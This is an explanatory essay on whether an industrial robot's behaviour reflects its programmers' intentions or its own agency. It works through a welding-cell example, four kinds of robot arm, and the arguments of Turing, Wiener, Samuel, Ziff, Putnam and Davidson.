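# Whether an industrial robot's behaviour reflects its programmers' intentions or its own agency

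## How an industrial robot is made to behave

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine, usually a jointed arm, that does factory work such as welding, painting, lifting and assembly. Philosophers of action ask whether its behaviour reflects its programmers' intentions or its own agency, and the answer also matters to engineers and courts. On one view, the robot is a tool, and everything it does results from somebody's plan. On another, some robots now select their movements in ways nobody planned, and deserve part of the credit or blame. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over versions of this question since the 1950s. Much of the argument depends on how a robot comes to move as it does.

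The usual definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", programmable in three or more axes, for automation in an industrial environment. A manipulator is a chain of segments that slide or turn relative to one another, and an axis is, roughly, one direction in which a joint can move. Reprogrammability separates robots from other factory machinery. IEEE's *Industrial robots* explains that people can retask a robot in software, unlike a transfer machine built for a single purpose.

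ISO also requires any robot to have "a degree of autonomy", which the standard defines as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The definition takes the tasks as given and does not specify who intends them. A robot can be autonomous in this sense without having any purposes.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, puts the number of industrial robots at work in factories in 2025 at five million, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, September 2026). Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the IFR forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. It bases its use of the term "industrial robot" on the ISO definition above.

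### One welding cell

For a cell that welds a steel bracket, the robot's maker delivers an arm, a controller in a cabinet, and a teach pendant, a hand-held unit for moving and programming the arm. This equipment cannot weld by itself. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the safety standard for the robot alone, treats the robot as "an incomplete machine". The arm becomes what ISO calls a robot system only when it has a tool, a task program, and whatever sensors and other equipment the job needs.

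The manufacturer does supply the program that underlies every task. A draft of the next ISO vocabulary, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), distinguishes two programs. The control program is the built-in set of instructions that fixes what the robot can do and how it responds, and only the manufacturer can modify it after installation. The task program holds the instructions for one specific job. A task programmer gives the arm a few poses (positions and orientations of the tool), and the control program works out how to turn the joints to get from each pose to the next. Under pose-to-pose control, the programmer cannot fix the route between poses. Near arm configurations called singularities, a small movement of the tool requires a very fast movement of some joint, and the draft warns that an operator may not expect these speeds. So even the simplest arm sometimes makes movements that nobody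 in the factory chose, although someone at the manufacturer chose the method that generates them, perhaps years earlier and without that particular job in mind.

A firm called the integrator then combines the robot with tools, sensors, fences and a task program into a working cell. It bolts a welding torch to the wrist and builds a fixture to hold the bracket. It enters the torch's weight and the position of its tip into the controller, limits the arm's range and speed, and wires up the guards and stops. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) has a section for each of these settings, which affect the robot's behaviour as much as the program does. If a collision bends the torch, every weld will miss the seam even though the code is unchanged. Many buyers act as their own integrator, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* notes that the requirements apply to whoever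 does the integration.

A process engineer then decides what a good weld is and finds the current, voltage and speed that produce it, usually by cutting up trial pieces. Somebody, often the same person, writes the task program. The common way is to drive the arm with the pendant to the start of the seam, store the position, drive it to the end and store that too. The draft vocabulary also lists guiding the arm by hand, and writing the program on a separate computer for later entry into the controller. Makers have their own robot languages, but a program for one straight seam comes down to something like this:

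```
1  WAIT         until clamp closed
2  MOVE joint   to P1   at 50 %
3  MOVE linear  to P2   at 200 mm/s
4  ARC ON       180 A, 21 V
5  MOVE linear  to P3   at 8 mm/s
6  ARC OFF
7  MOVE linear  to P4   at 200 mm/s
8  MOVE joint   to P0   at 50 %
```

Line 1 keeps the arm at rest until a switch on the fixture closes. Line 2 moves it at half its top speed to P1, a point clear of the work. The word "joint" in that line means that the controller determines the route. Line 3 moves the torch in a straight line to P2, where the seam begins. Line 4 strikes the arc with the process engineer's current and voltage, and line 5 makes the weld by moving the torch along the seam to P3 at eight millimetres a second. Line 6 turns off the arc, line 7 backs the torch away to P4, and line 8 returns the arm to its rest position, P0.

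Nothing in the program refers to a bracket, a seam or a person. If the clamp closes on an empty fixture, the arm still carries out the weld. If a fitter leans into the arm's path, the program has no instruction for it, so his safety depends on the fence and stops that the integrator installed.

Finally, the operator loads the brackets, starts the robot, watches it, and stops it. In the 2021 vocabulary, that is the operator's whole role. The 2025 draft adds "parameter and program changes", which is closer to practice in many plants, where an operator may adjust the current slightly or move a point by a millimetre when the seams begin to drift. By then, at least four parties have contributed to the plan the weld follows. The word "programmers" covers everyone who determines how a robot will behave, including those who supply the data or rewards for robots that learn, and they do not always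 want the same thing.

### Four arms

Four arms in one factory could all handle that bracket and have the same joints and motors. They differ in how their programmers decided what they would do.

Arm 1 replays taught positions. It runs the program above several hundred times a shift and returns to within a fraction of a millimetre of each stored point. Sensors inside the joints let the controller correct the arm's own position, but no sensor detects the bracket. If the bracket is shifted a centimetre to the left in its fixture, Arm 1 will lay a sound weld a centimetre to the right of the seam.

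Arm 2 uses a camera and follows written rules. It lifts finished brackets off a conveyor belt, where they arrive at any angle. Software finds the outline of each bracket in the image and computes its position, and the task program shifts the grip to match. ISO calls this sensory control, meaning that motion or force is adjusted to the readings of outward-facing sensors. Another rule sends a bracket to the scrap bin if its flange is more than two millimetres out of true. No programmer chose the exact motion for each bracket in advance, but someone wrote the rule that determines it from the camera's measurement. When Arm 2 scraps a good bracket, an engineer can usually find the line of code or the measurement responsible.

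Arm 3 learned by trial and error to pick loose brackets out of a bin, where they tangle in too many ways for anyone to list. Its engineers set a reward, a number that training makes as large as possible. For example, the arm might gain a point for every bracket lifted clear and lose points for every collision. A training program then ran a very large number of attempts, most of them in simulation, and kept adjusting the arm's policy towards moves that had scored well. The policy is the learned function that turns sensor readings into the robot's next action. The engineers chose the reward, the sensors and the speed limits, but they did not specify how to grip a bracket. Suppose Arm 3 now nudges a bracket against the wall of the bin to turn it over before gripping it. No line of code specifies that move, and it may have surprised the engineers. Engineers usually freeze such a policy before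 the arm goes to work, so the arm does not keep learning on the factory floor.

Arm 4 runs on a general model, a large neural network trained on recordings of people steering robot arms through many different tasks. Engineers call it a vision-language-action model because it turns camera images and a sentence into motion. The operator types "put the good brackets in the blue tray", and the arm does that, or something close to it. Possibly nobody ever demonstrated that task with those brackets, and the people who gave the demonstrations may have been folding towels at another firm. The typed sentence replaces part of the task program that Arm 1 used, but it is far vaguer. It doesn't specify what makes a bracket good, or what the arm should do if there is a coffee cup in the tray. The model fills these gaps from its training, well or badly.

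Arms like the first two do most of the world's factory work. That is not much in doubt, although IFR's release gives no exact share for each kind: it reports the five million only as a world total and sorts the year's new installations by country. An undated lecture from Lancaster University describes industrial robots as machines that "operate according to prescription", mainly in fenced areas and with finite options, which still fits the ordinary welding line. According to All About Industries, the federation's list of trends for 2026 includes independent learning among the things "expected" of robots. Learned picking is further along than that wording suggests, especially in warehouses. The distinction between Arms 2 and 3 is also less sharp in practice, because a trained network often handles vision for an arm whose motions still follow written rules.

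Robots like Arm 4, which run on a general model, are mostly in pilot projects. The closest available figure is for humanoids, robots of human-like appearance that are often used to test general models. About 7,000 were sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to IFR figures in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many did no productive work, because research institutions and companies had bought them to generate training data, and carmakers were trying out single-digit or at most double-digit numbers in their plants. Humanoid sales are an imperfect proxy for the use of general models, because a humanoid can run on written rules and a general model can drive an ordinary arm bolted to the floor. IFR points out that to compete with conventional automation, humanoids have to match its cycle times, energy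 consumption and maintenance costs. An arm that replays eight lines of code is hard to match on all three.

### What the words mean

People who work with robots talk casually about what an arm "wants" or "decides". This is harmless until someone has to establish who or what was responsible for an action, and then the words need clear definitions.

*Behaviour* is whatever a system does. Arm 1 tracing a seam is behaviour, and so is Arm 1 dripping grease on the floor. An *action* is behaviour that an agent does for a reason. A fitter who pulls the stop cord because she sees smoke has acted. If she trips and catches the cord with her sleeve, the line still stops, but stopping it was not her action.

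An *intention* is a state that commits an agent to doing something and guides how the agent does it. A process engineer who intends to produce a sound seam picks a current, cuts up a trial piece to check the result, and changes the current if the seam is poor. A *motive* is something an agent wants or values that explains why the agent acts. The engineer's motive may be pride in the work or fear of losing a customer, and a colleague with the same intention could have a different motive.

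*Agency* is the capacity to act, rather than merely be moved or used. A crane driver has this capacity, but the crane's hook does not. *Moral agency* is the capacity to act in ways that can fittingly be praised or blamed. It requires more than agency, which on most accounts includes some grasp of the reasons for and against an action. A cat that catches mice in a warehouse is plausibly an agent, but nobody holds it morally responsible for what it does. Whether something is conscious is a separate question, and answering it would not by itself settle whether that thing has agency or moral agency.

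Engineers use "agent" more narrowly. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes the effects, and uses the feedback to adapt its policy. On a strict reading, Arm 3 is an agent during training and stops being one when the engineers freeze its policy. This definition is workable for a course on software, but it does not settle whether the arm ever acted for a reason, because it assumes that what the arm does is action.

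### Cause, purpose and answerability

Suppose a supervisor tapes down the safety switch on the welding cell's gate so the production line can keep running while people clean. Arm 1 executes line 8 of its program, swings back to its rest position and strikes a cleaner.

The motion had many causes, including the controller that computed the route, the programmer who stored P0, and the operator who pressed start. The arm was also a cause, in the way that a falling rock is part of the cause of a dent. The swing was an ordinary part of making a bracket, so it served the purpose of the people who wanted brackets welded, but the blow served nobody's purpose. The supervisor or the firm is probably responsible for the motion, whatever a court would make of the details, even though the supervisor stored no position and wrote none of the program.

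With Arm 1, the robot appears only in the answer about causes. If Arm 3 hit the cleaner instead, it might do so because it swings wide, and it might swing wide because wide swings happened to lift more brackets in training. The causes would then also include a policy and a reward, and the question of purpose would be much harder. The wide swing serves the engineers' aim of emptying the bin, but by a means that none of them had in mind. A claim that the aim behind the swing itself must therefore be the arm's needs more support than the fact that the arm produced the motion, because Arm 1 produced its motion too.

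## The claim that a machine has only its programmer's intentions

On the opposite view, any purpose in a machine's behaviour is that of the people who built and programmed it. Few would dispute this for Arm 1. But the view's mid-twentieth-century defenders meant it to cover every machine, including machines that learn, and its critics thought it was false of those.

### Lovelace and Turing

Ada Lovelace gave the view its best-known wording in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was describing what the engine could do and didn't mention intentions, but her remark is easily extended to them, because if a machine does only what somebody ordered, its purposes seem to belong to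 whoever gave the order.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing answered a version of Ada Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never surprise anyone. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. A programmer doesn't automatically know everything that follows from her instructions, just as a person who knows some facts doesn't automatically know all their consequences.

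Still, surprise is weak evidence about a machine. A bridge that sags under a load can surprise an engineer who miscalculated, but that doesn't suggest the bridge had intentions. Turing anticipated the objection that surprise comes from the person who feels it and does the machine no credit. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes the same mental act. That is fair, but it supports neither side, because how surprising or predictable an action is doesn't show whether the person or machine that performed it also originated it.

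Turing's other reply matters more for robots. He proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. He pointed out that the teacher would often know little about what was happening inside the machine, even if she could roughly predict its behaviour, whereas someone who programs an ordinary calculation has a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Turing also explained how a machine that obeys fixed rules could learn, given that learning changes the rules. He said the rules for learning stay fixed, and learning changes only lesser rules that hold for a time.

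Arm 3 is close to what he described. The engineers knew how to order the training, and the training led Arm 3 to nudge a bracket against the wall of the bin. Lovelace's remark is true of Arm 3 only if ordering the training counts as ordering the nudge. But in that sense it is true of almost anything a machine could ever do, so it doesn't help decide whose idea the nudge was.

### Wiener on machines that learn

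By the end of the decade, programs for checkers (draughts) had begun to learn from play and improve. They are the main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener rejected outright the saying that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He also thought people drew a dangerous conclusion from it, that humans will always be able to correct a machine they have made.

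A checkers program that learns can score each position it could move to on factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, giving each factor a weight. In a made-up example, the program counts six points for every piece it is ahead and one point for every move open to it. A position that is one piece up with two moves open scores 8, and a level position with seven moves open scores 7, so the program takes the piece. If the program then compares the games it won with those it lost, and its learning procedure lowers the weight of a piece from six to four, the scores become 6 and 7, and the program passes up the piece for mobility. The programmer chose the two factors and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but nobody chose to value that much mobility above a piece.

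Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of working and training, such programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He admitted that they could weigh only the factors on a rigid list, but he credited them with originality in their tactics and in the weighting behind their strategy.

Wiener concluded that programming of this kind deprives designers of an effective understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions and of what "the real tactical intentions" of its operations may be. He never argues that the machine has intentions, although the phrase suggests it. His worry is practical. People may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but they may do so too late to stop it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped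 production six months earlier.

That owner did not want a warehouse full of bottles, and it would be strange to say that the factory wanted one. The bottles piled up because the instruction left out part of what he meant. So a machine can produce a result its programmer did not intend without anyone else, including the machine, having intended it.

Wiener's phrase suggests an argument against attributing a machine's purposes to its programmer, though he didn't spell it out. People usually know what they intend without investigating. The process engineer can explain straight away why she set the current at 180 amps. If the engineers of Arm 3 have to study its logs for a week to find out what one of its movements achieves, they probably didn't intend that result all along.

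### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM was well placed to answer Wiener, because he had written a famous checkers program that learned, described in his *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, the program began beating him quite early on. Samuel was not inclined to credit it with a will. His reply to Wiener appeared in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central claims. A machine is not a genie, he wrote, and nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that the intentions it seems to show are those the programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified.

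In steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in.
2. What programmers put in are their own intentions, and rules for deriving further intentions from them.
3. So any intention a machine seems to have is either one that the programmer specified or one that follows from those by the programmer's rules.
4. An intention that follows from a person's intentions by that person's rules is still that person's intention.
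5. So a machine has no intentions of its own.

Samuel asserts premise 1 in nearly these words. He never states premise 4, that an intention derived by following a rule belongs to whoever held the original intention. He says that the specified intentions are the programmer's and that the subsidiary ones derive from them, but he does not say whose the subsidiary ones are. The argument needs premise 4 because an intention could otherwise derive from the programmer's intentions but belong to someone or something else.

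Whether Premise 1 is true depends on what "put in" means. If it means that the program and its inputs together determine the output, the premise is true of Samuel's checkers program. A program that rewrites its own rules is not a counterexample, because it rewrites them by some further rule. But the checkers program's inputs included the games, and the programmer did not write his opponents' moves. Similarly, Arm 3 learned partly from the way brackets tip over when pushed against a wall, and no engineer had to put that in as a tactic. On this meaning, the premise is compatible with a machine doing a great deal that nobody had in mind. If "put in" means that somebody foresaw or intended the output, the premise is false even of the checkers program.

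Premise 4 is plausible when one person does all the deriving. The process engineer intends a sound seam, works out that it needs 180 amps, and so intends 180 amps. But suppose a second person does the deriving. A factory owner wants brackets delivered and tells his dispatcher always to use the cheapest carrier. She looks up the prices and books a haulier he has never heard of. Her intention to book that haulier derives from his intentions by his rule, but it is plainly hers. He may have to answer for the booking, but he didn't form the intention to use that haulier.

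Samuel would presumably say that the dispatcher has a will and could have refused, while a program can't refuse anything. If that is right, the machine lacks intentions because it lacks a will, not because it follows rules. But Samuel only asserts that a machine has no will, which gives a critic who doubts this no reason to change her mind.

A programmer also doesn't intend everything her rules produce. Someone can know how to find prime numbers without having any belief about what the four-hundredth one is. Similarly, the engineers of Arm 3 intended it to find some way of lifting brackets clear, but no particular way. The nudge carries out their intention only in the loose sense that it is one of many methods that would have satisfied them.

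None of this makes the nudge the arm's intention. When a clerk adds a column of invoices on an adding machine, the total follows by rule, and neither the clerk nor the machine intends that figure. Samuel fails to show that subsidiary intentions stay with the programmer, but an opponent who attributes them to the machine has to explain why they count as intentions when the clerk's total does not.

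Samuel ended by arguing that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe in magic, or else believe that human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines. Many philosophers would accept neither. According to compatibilism, a person's choices can have complete physical causes and still be her own if they come about in the right way, for example through her own reasons. A compatibilist can grant that people are mechanical in some sense without calling the will an illusion. But she also can't deny that Arm 3 has a will merely because it is mechanical, and would have to point to something more specific about how it works.

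Samuel did not change his mind about Wiener. *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) Samuel still thought Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He could also quote a 1952 passage in which Wiener himself denied that the danger of machines lay in any independent will. But Wiener was not consistent. In a 1949 text that Vice quotes, he had warned that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance. Whether computers turned out to be dangerous has little bearing on premise 4, since a machine could be harmless or dangerous with or without aims of its own.

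### Ziff on the makers of robots

The philosopher Paul Ziff reached a conclusion like Samuel's from the meanings of words. Writing in the journal *Analysis* at the end of the 1950s, he denied that robots could have feelings, and he said much the same about reasoning, intentions and purposes. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), which defends a similar position, sets out his argument that "the robot feels tired", taken literally, is a contradiction, because only living creatures can literally feel tired and robots are mechanisms, which are not alive. On Ziff's view, a robot may take things but cannot borrow them, and it may say the words of an apology without apologising.

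This argument depends on what words mean, so better engineering cannot overturn it. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, points out that it does not depend on any particular technology, and Arm 4 is no more alive than Arm 1. But because the argument is about words, it is less informative than it looks. An early response to Turing, *Can Machines Think?*, observes that people define machines as lacking thought, feeling and will, so the puzzle is partly of their own making. Even if "intend" really does apply only to living things, somebody could introduce a new word for whatever state plays the same role in a machine, and ask whether Arm 3 has that state. The answer would depend on how Arm 3 works, and we cannot learn that from the meaning of "intend".

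J. J. C. Smart, a philosopher who held that the mind is physical, disputed Ziff's thesis in *Professor Ziff on robots* (1958). Hilary Putnam later answered a version that he had heard from Ziff in conversation but did not want to attribute to him. In that version, whether something is alive depends on its structure, not its behaviour. If a flower turns out to have gears and vacuum tubes inside, people call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, replied that plants hardly behave at all, so it is natural to judge them by structure. With something that acts like an animal or a person, the organisation of its behaviour matters much more. He imagined two artefacts with the same psychology and the same degree of programming, one made of soft protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. On Ziff's account, the soft one might be alive and conscious while the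 hard one was a mere machine. Putnam found it implausible that the meaning of "alive" could require that conclusion. He also observed that people can imagine, absurdly or not, a robot that hates humans but cannot imagine a married bachelor, so the idea of such a robot may be false but is not a contradiction.

Ziff also argued that what a robot does depends on "the whim of the man who makes it". Its maker could have it act tired after lifting a feather, or cry out when someone strokes it. Ziff held that such arbitrary behaviour expresses no state of the robot's own, so there are no psychological truths about robots, only about the people who make them.

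This argument works well against a warning lamp. An engineer could make Arm 1 show "TIRED" after it lifts a single washer, and an onlooker would learn something about the engineer from the sign but nothing about the arm. Arm 3's nudge isn't arbitrary in this way. The engineers could get different behaviour by changing the reward, but they didn't decide that the nudge would persist. Given that reward and that bin, it persists because it gets brackets out.

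*Why Life is Necessary for Mind* gives a better version of Ziff's point, one that doesn't rely on whims. A robot might respond sensibly to its surroundings and still have no interests or concerns apart from its designers'. The essay's example is an assembly-line robot that keeps "trying" to weld a joint and failing because the work is out of position. If anyone's intentions are frustrated, they are those of the people who run the line. That is surely right about Arm 1, which would make the same motions over an empty fixture. For Arm 3, the equivalent claim is that the reward is the engineers' and represents nothing that matters to the arm. This may well be true, but it is a claim about needs and interests, and it doesn't follow from the fact that engineers chose the reward. Similarly, a parent's choice of school doesn't show that a child has no interest in learning.

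### Putnam and the phonograph record

The rest of Putnam's paper concerns a robot called Oscar, which obeys the same psychological laws as a human being, whatever it is made of. Putnam called such a robot psychologically isomorphic to people. He asked whether Oscar would be conscious, and began with some popular reasons for answering no.

The phonograph-record argument holds that a robot "plays" behaviour only as a record plays music, so when people laugh at a robot's joke they are really enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam answered that this overlooks robots that learn. He agreed that a robot would be uninteresting if its brain were just a library of routines, each imagined in full detail by the programmer. Such a robot could never learn anything the programmer did not already know, so it could not be like Oscar, the robot Putnam imagined. Oscar might start out as helpless as a newborn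 and pick up a culture by growing up among people. If Oscar one day made up a joke, the programmer would have invented a system capable of producing new jokes, but not that joke.

Putnam added that someone who builds a robot to obey certain psychological laws will not, in general, know how it will behave in real life. Similarly, a psychologist could know every law of human psychology and still be little better than anyone else at predicting what a particular person will do.

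According to the reprogramming argument, a robot has no character of its own, because somebody could reprogram it at any time to do the opposite of what it did before. A human reprogrammed to have a completely predetermined set of responses would be a kind of monster. Putnam replied that this argument too assumes that programmed behaviour must be predictable and lack spontaneity. If a brain operation turned a criminal into a good citizen but left him able to learn and change, perhaps even back into a criminal, the surgeon would not have created a monster. Oscar would be open to reprogramming to the same extent as a human.

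Putnam thought all such arguments had a deeper fault. They rely on robots being artefacts, and on their being physical, deterministic systems whose designers selected their behaviour in advance. But people could have been like that too. If humanity discovered that it was an artefact whose creators had anticipated everything anyone would ever say, the arguments would imply that nobody had ever been conscious, which is absurd. The arguments also don't apply to every imaginable robot, because some would not have their behaviour laid out in advance.

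Putnam found the arguments that Oscar is conscious as poor as the arguments that it is not. He held that the matter "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", and that the decision is whether to treat robots as fellow members of a linguistic community. He preferred to extend the concept of consciousness to them. His commentator at the symposium thought him too ready "to give robots the vote", and doubted the assumptions about human beings behind the idea of a psychologically isomorphic robot.

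### From consciousness to agency

Putnam was writing about consciousness, and not all of his replies apply equally well to agency. His reply about learning shows that a programmer can build the system that produces a move without being the author of that move, whether the move is a grip or a joke. It does not show that the system is the author. Calling Oscar the author seems natural because Putnam stipulates that Oscar has a complete human psychology, but we can assume only that Arm 3 has a policy for picking up brackets.

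Putnam's point about prediction is less useful. It refutes the idea that the programmer had every move in mind beforehand, but it doesn't show that the robot is an agent. Nobody thinks the weather is an agent, even though it can't be predicted a month ahead.

The reprogramming argument looks stronger against real arms than against Oscar. An engineer can load a new policy into Arm 3 and keep nothing of the old one, which no surgeon can do to a person, so Putnam's reply doesn't cover this case. But the arm can have dispositions today even if somebody could replace them tomorrow, just as a wall that somebody could repaint already has a colour. The argument therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that an agent must be able to resist, or at least notice, a change in its own aims.

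Putnam's thought about human artefacts is the one that best applies to robots, though it is weaker there than for people. If people learned that they had makers, they would hardly conclude that they had never done anything for a reason, so being an artefact does not by itself rule out agency. Putnam's story also has the makers anticipating every word, which is more troubling. A toothache would still hurt if someone had planned it, but a person who found out that others had arranged her every choice might reasonably ask whether those choices had been hers, and might doubt even more whether anyone should blame her for them. The later argument that robots have only derived agency, as extensions of their makers or users, starts from that kind of doubt. Applying it to a particular robot arm requires knowing how much its makers arranged.

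### Which arm is the record

The programmers arranged nearly all of Arm 1's behaviour. Somebody had the whole weld in mind before the arm made it, and its quality reflects the process engineer's skill. The comparison with a phonograph record therefore fits closely, except for the routes that the controller computes.

Arm 2's grip follows from a rule its programmer wrote, as in the machine Samuel describes. The arm is not quite a record, because nobody recorded its grip on a bracket lying at 37 degrees. The idea that subsidiary intentions stay with the programmer fits this arm best, if it fits any of the four, because the person who wrote the rule understood its purpose and roughly what it would do in each case.

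The comparison with Putnam's dull robot fails for Arm 3, even after the engineers have frozen the policy. The dull robot plays back routines that a programmer had imagined in full detail, but no programmer imagined the nudge. The frozen policy also does more than play back what it learned, because it responds to tangles of brackets that never came up in training.

Arm 4 learned from recordings of people steering other arms, so some of the dexterity in its grip may belong to someone who spent a month folding towels by remote control. But the model does more than find the nearest demonstration and repeat it. When the operator types "put the good brackets in the blue tray", the arm manages it with parts that no demonstrator ever handled, so there is no recording of that job to replay.

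## When a robot's motion carries out a person's intention

Arm 1 lays a sound seam this morning from a program that a process engineer stored last year. Most people would say that the weld reflects her intentions. It carries out her intention only if it is what she wanted and it comes about because she wanted it. It isn't enough that the weld results from something she did on purpose. If she had typed 280 amps instead of 180 and the arc had burned through the bracket, the hole would also have resulted from a current she entered on purpose. Nor is it enough that the weld is the kind she wanted, because a stranger in another country may be making an identical weld by hand, and she has no part in that one.

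### Acting with an intention

*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), which includes papers going back to 1963, gives the best-known account of what that "because" means in human action. Donald Davidson argued that someone who acts for a reason has a pro-attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. "Pro-attitude" is a deliberately broad term that covers desires, a sense of duty, moral principles and passing whims. The engineer wants sound seams, believes that 180 amps will produce them, and so types 180.

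Davidson also held that the attitude and the belief cause the action, which many philosophers at the time denied. He pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something but do it for a different reason. The engineer may know that 180 amps also saves electricity, and be in favour of saving it, but if she chose the figure only for the sake of the seam, her reason to save electricity justifies the choice without having caused it.

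Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out a later version of the account as three conditions. A person does A with the intention of doing B if and only if:

1. she has a pro-attitude towards actions of type B;
2. she believes that by doing A she will do B;
3. that attitude and that belief cause her to do A, in the right way.

The same act can be described in many ways. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are all one act, but his reason for flipping the switch was not a reason for alerting the prowler. So an act is intentional only under some of its descriptions, and Davidson held that a person is the agent of an act if it is intentional under at least one of them. An officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck* believing it to be the *Tirpitz* has sunk the *Bismarck*, though not intentionally. Likewise,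 when the engineer stores a point to program a weld, she may also put the torch cable where it will rub against the fixture. She then damages the cable, but not intentionally.

### Who welds the bracket today

Davidson was writing about what people do, and it is less clear what to say about a robot arm that moves while the engineer is at home. He thought that people's most basic actions, the ones they don't do by doing something else, are all bodily movements, counting even standing still and doing sums as movements. In *Action and Trying*, McGinn quotes his summary: "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature". On this view, the engineer's part in this morning's weld ended when she stopped pressing keys.

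The engineer may still have welded the bracket. If someone poisons a man's grapefruit and he dies of it, the poisoning and the killing are, for Davidson, the same act, even if the death comes much later. By the same reasoning, if the engineer welded this bracket at all, she did it by storing the points, perhaps before anyone had cut the steel. That sounds absurd, and Davidson found the timing awkward even in simpler cases. He proposed one answer to whether Odysseus slew Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died, and later abandoned it for another. The oddity may be partly verbal, since nobody calls the poisoner a killer until the victim is dead.

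Other philosophers count actions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action mentions the option of treating a movement's consequences as parts of a further action that the movement generates, which would make the welding a separate action from the typing. *Agents and their Actions* denies that actions are events at all. Frederick Stoutland, in a passage reproduced on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011), contrasts Davidson's picture with Elizabeth Anscombe's, on which acting extends beyond the body to things like a hammer or a pair of skis.

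Anscombe's picture suits an engineer who is driving the arm with the pendant, watching the torch and correcting it, but it doesn't suit this morning's weld, because nothing she does today guides the torch. The operator who pressed start has a better claim to be welding the bracket, although he may not know the current. McGinn raises a different doubt about Davidson's line. The body is part of nature too, as a paralysed patient discovers when he tries to move his arm and can't, so perhaps people never do more than try. On either view, the engineer's contribution ended last year, whether it ended with the movement of her fingers or with her trying to move them.

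A robot's motion is an effect of its programmer's action, not something she is doing, but it can still carry out her intention. Under conditions adapted from Davidson, it does so if she wanted motions of that kind, if she wrote the program because she believed it would produce them, and if the program produced this one in roughly the way she expected. She doesn't need to know that the motion is happening. In Davidson's example, a man presses hard as he writes in order to make ten carbon copies. He may be making them intentionally without knowing that he is, because he knows only that he is trying.

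### Intending a rule and intending a motion

On this test the programmer only has to want motions of a certain kind. Davidson noticed that all wanting is general in this way. A man who turns on a light does so at a precise moment and in a particular manner, but countless other actions would also have satisfied his desire to turn it on. So a robot's motion can carry out a person's intention even if nobody chose that exact motion, just as a person can intentionally reach for a cup without choosing the exact path of her hand.

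Still, the man at the switch has a belief about the particular thing he is doing now, as well as the general want. A programmer who writes a rule intends the arm to do one thing whenever another is the case, but she has no belief about the bracket that arrives at 10.14 this morning. Arm 2 follows the programmer's rule, but the number it uses depends on the bracket. It resembles a toy car that Berkich imagines, which has an echo-locator and takes its route from a disk that notches itself in response to obstacles.

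So the programmer can intend the rule without intending each motion that falls under it, which Samuel overlooked. Arm 2, for example, scraps any bracket more than two millimetres out. Suppose the last bracket of an urgent order is 2.1 millimetres out and the arm bins it, though the customer would happily have taken it. The programmer intended the arm to bin brackets like this one, but she didn't intend it to bin this particular bracket, and she would have pulled it out if she had been there.

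The programmer can hardly complain that the arm malfunctioned, though, because it followed her rule. People adopt rules partly so that they don't have to decide each case, and they accept that some results will be bad. A motion that follows her rule is therefore more plausibly what she intended than a random twitch would be. This is less plausible when the rule defeats the purpose she wrote it for.

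### Five welds under one rule

Suppose the factory now gives Arm 2 a welding torch and a camera that measures how far each bracket is from its expected position. The specification's one rule is to shift the weld path by the camera's offset if that offset is 5 mm or less, and otherwise to stop. The programmer wants the weld on the seam, and she chose 5 mm because a bracket further out than that has probably slipped its clamp. Below, "written rule" means the sentence in the specification, not the code that is supposed to implement it. In every case the bracket is actually 3.2 mm out of place, and a weld more than 1 mm off the seam is scrap.

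| What happens | Camera's offset | Shift of the path | Where the weld lands | Fits the written rule? | Fits the programmer's aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 3.2 mm | 3.2 mm | On the seam | Yes | Yes |
| Glare causes a false reading | 4.8 mm | 4.8 mm | 1.6 mm too far | Yes | No |
| A coding error reverses the shift | 3.2 mm | 3.2 mm the wrong way | 6.4 mm off | No | No |
| A worn gear loses 1.6 mm | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm | 1.6 mm short | No | No |
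| Glare and worn gear together | 4.8 mm | 3.2 mm | On the seam | No | Yes |

When everything works, the motion carries out the programmer's intention, even though the figure 3.2 never crossed her mind.

With the glare, the arm follows the rule exactly and ruins the bracket. The fault lies in her belief that the camera's number would match the bracket's position, because the rule served her aim only if it did. The same motion would have broken the rule if she had written "shift by the bracket's true offset", but a program can use only a measured offset, so any rule for a robot with sensors can fail in this way.

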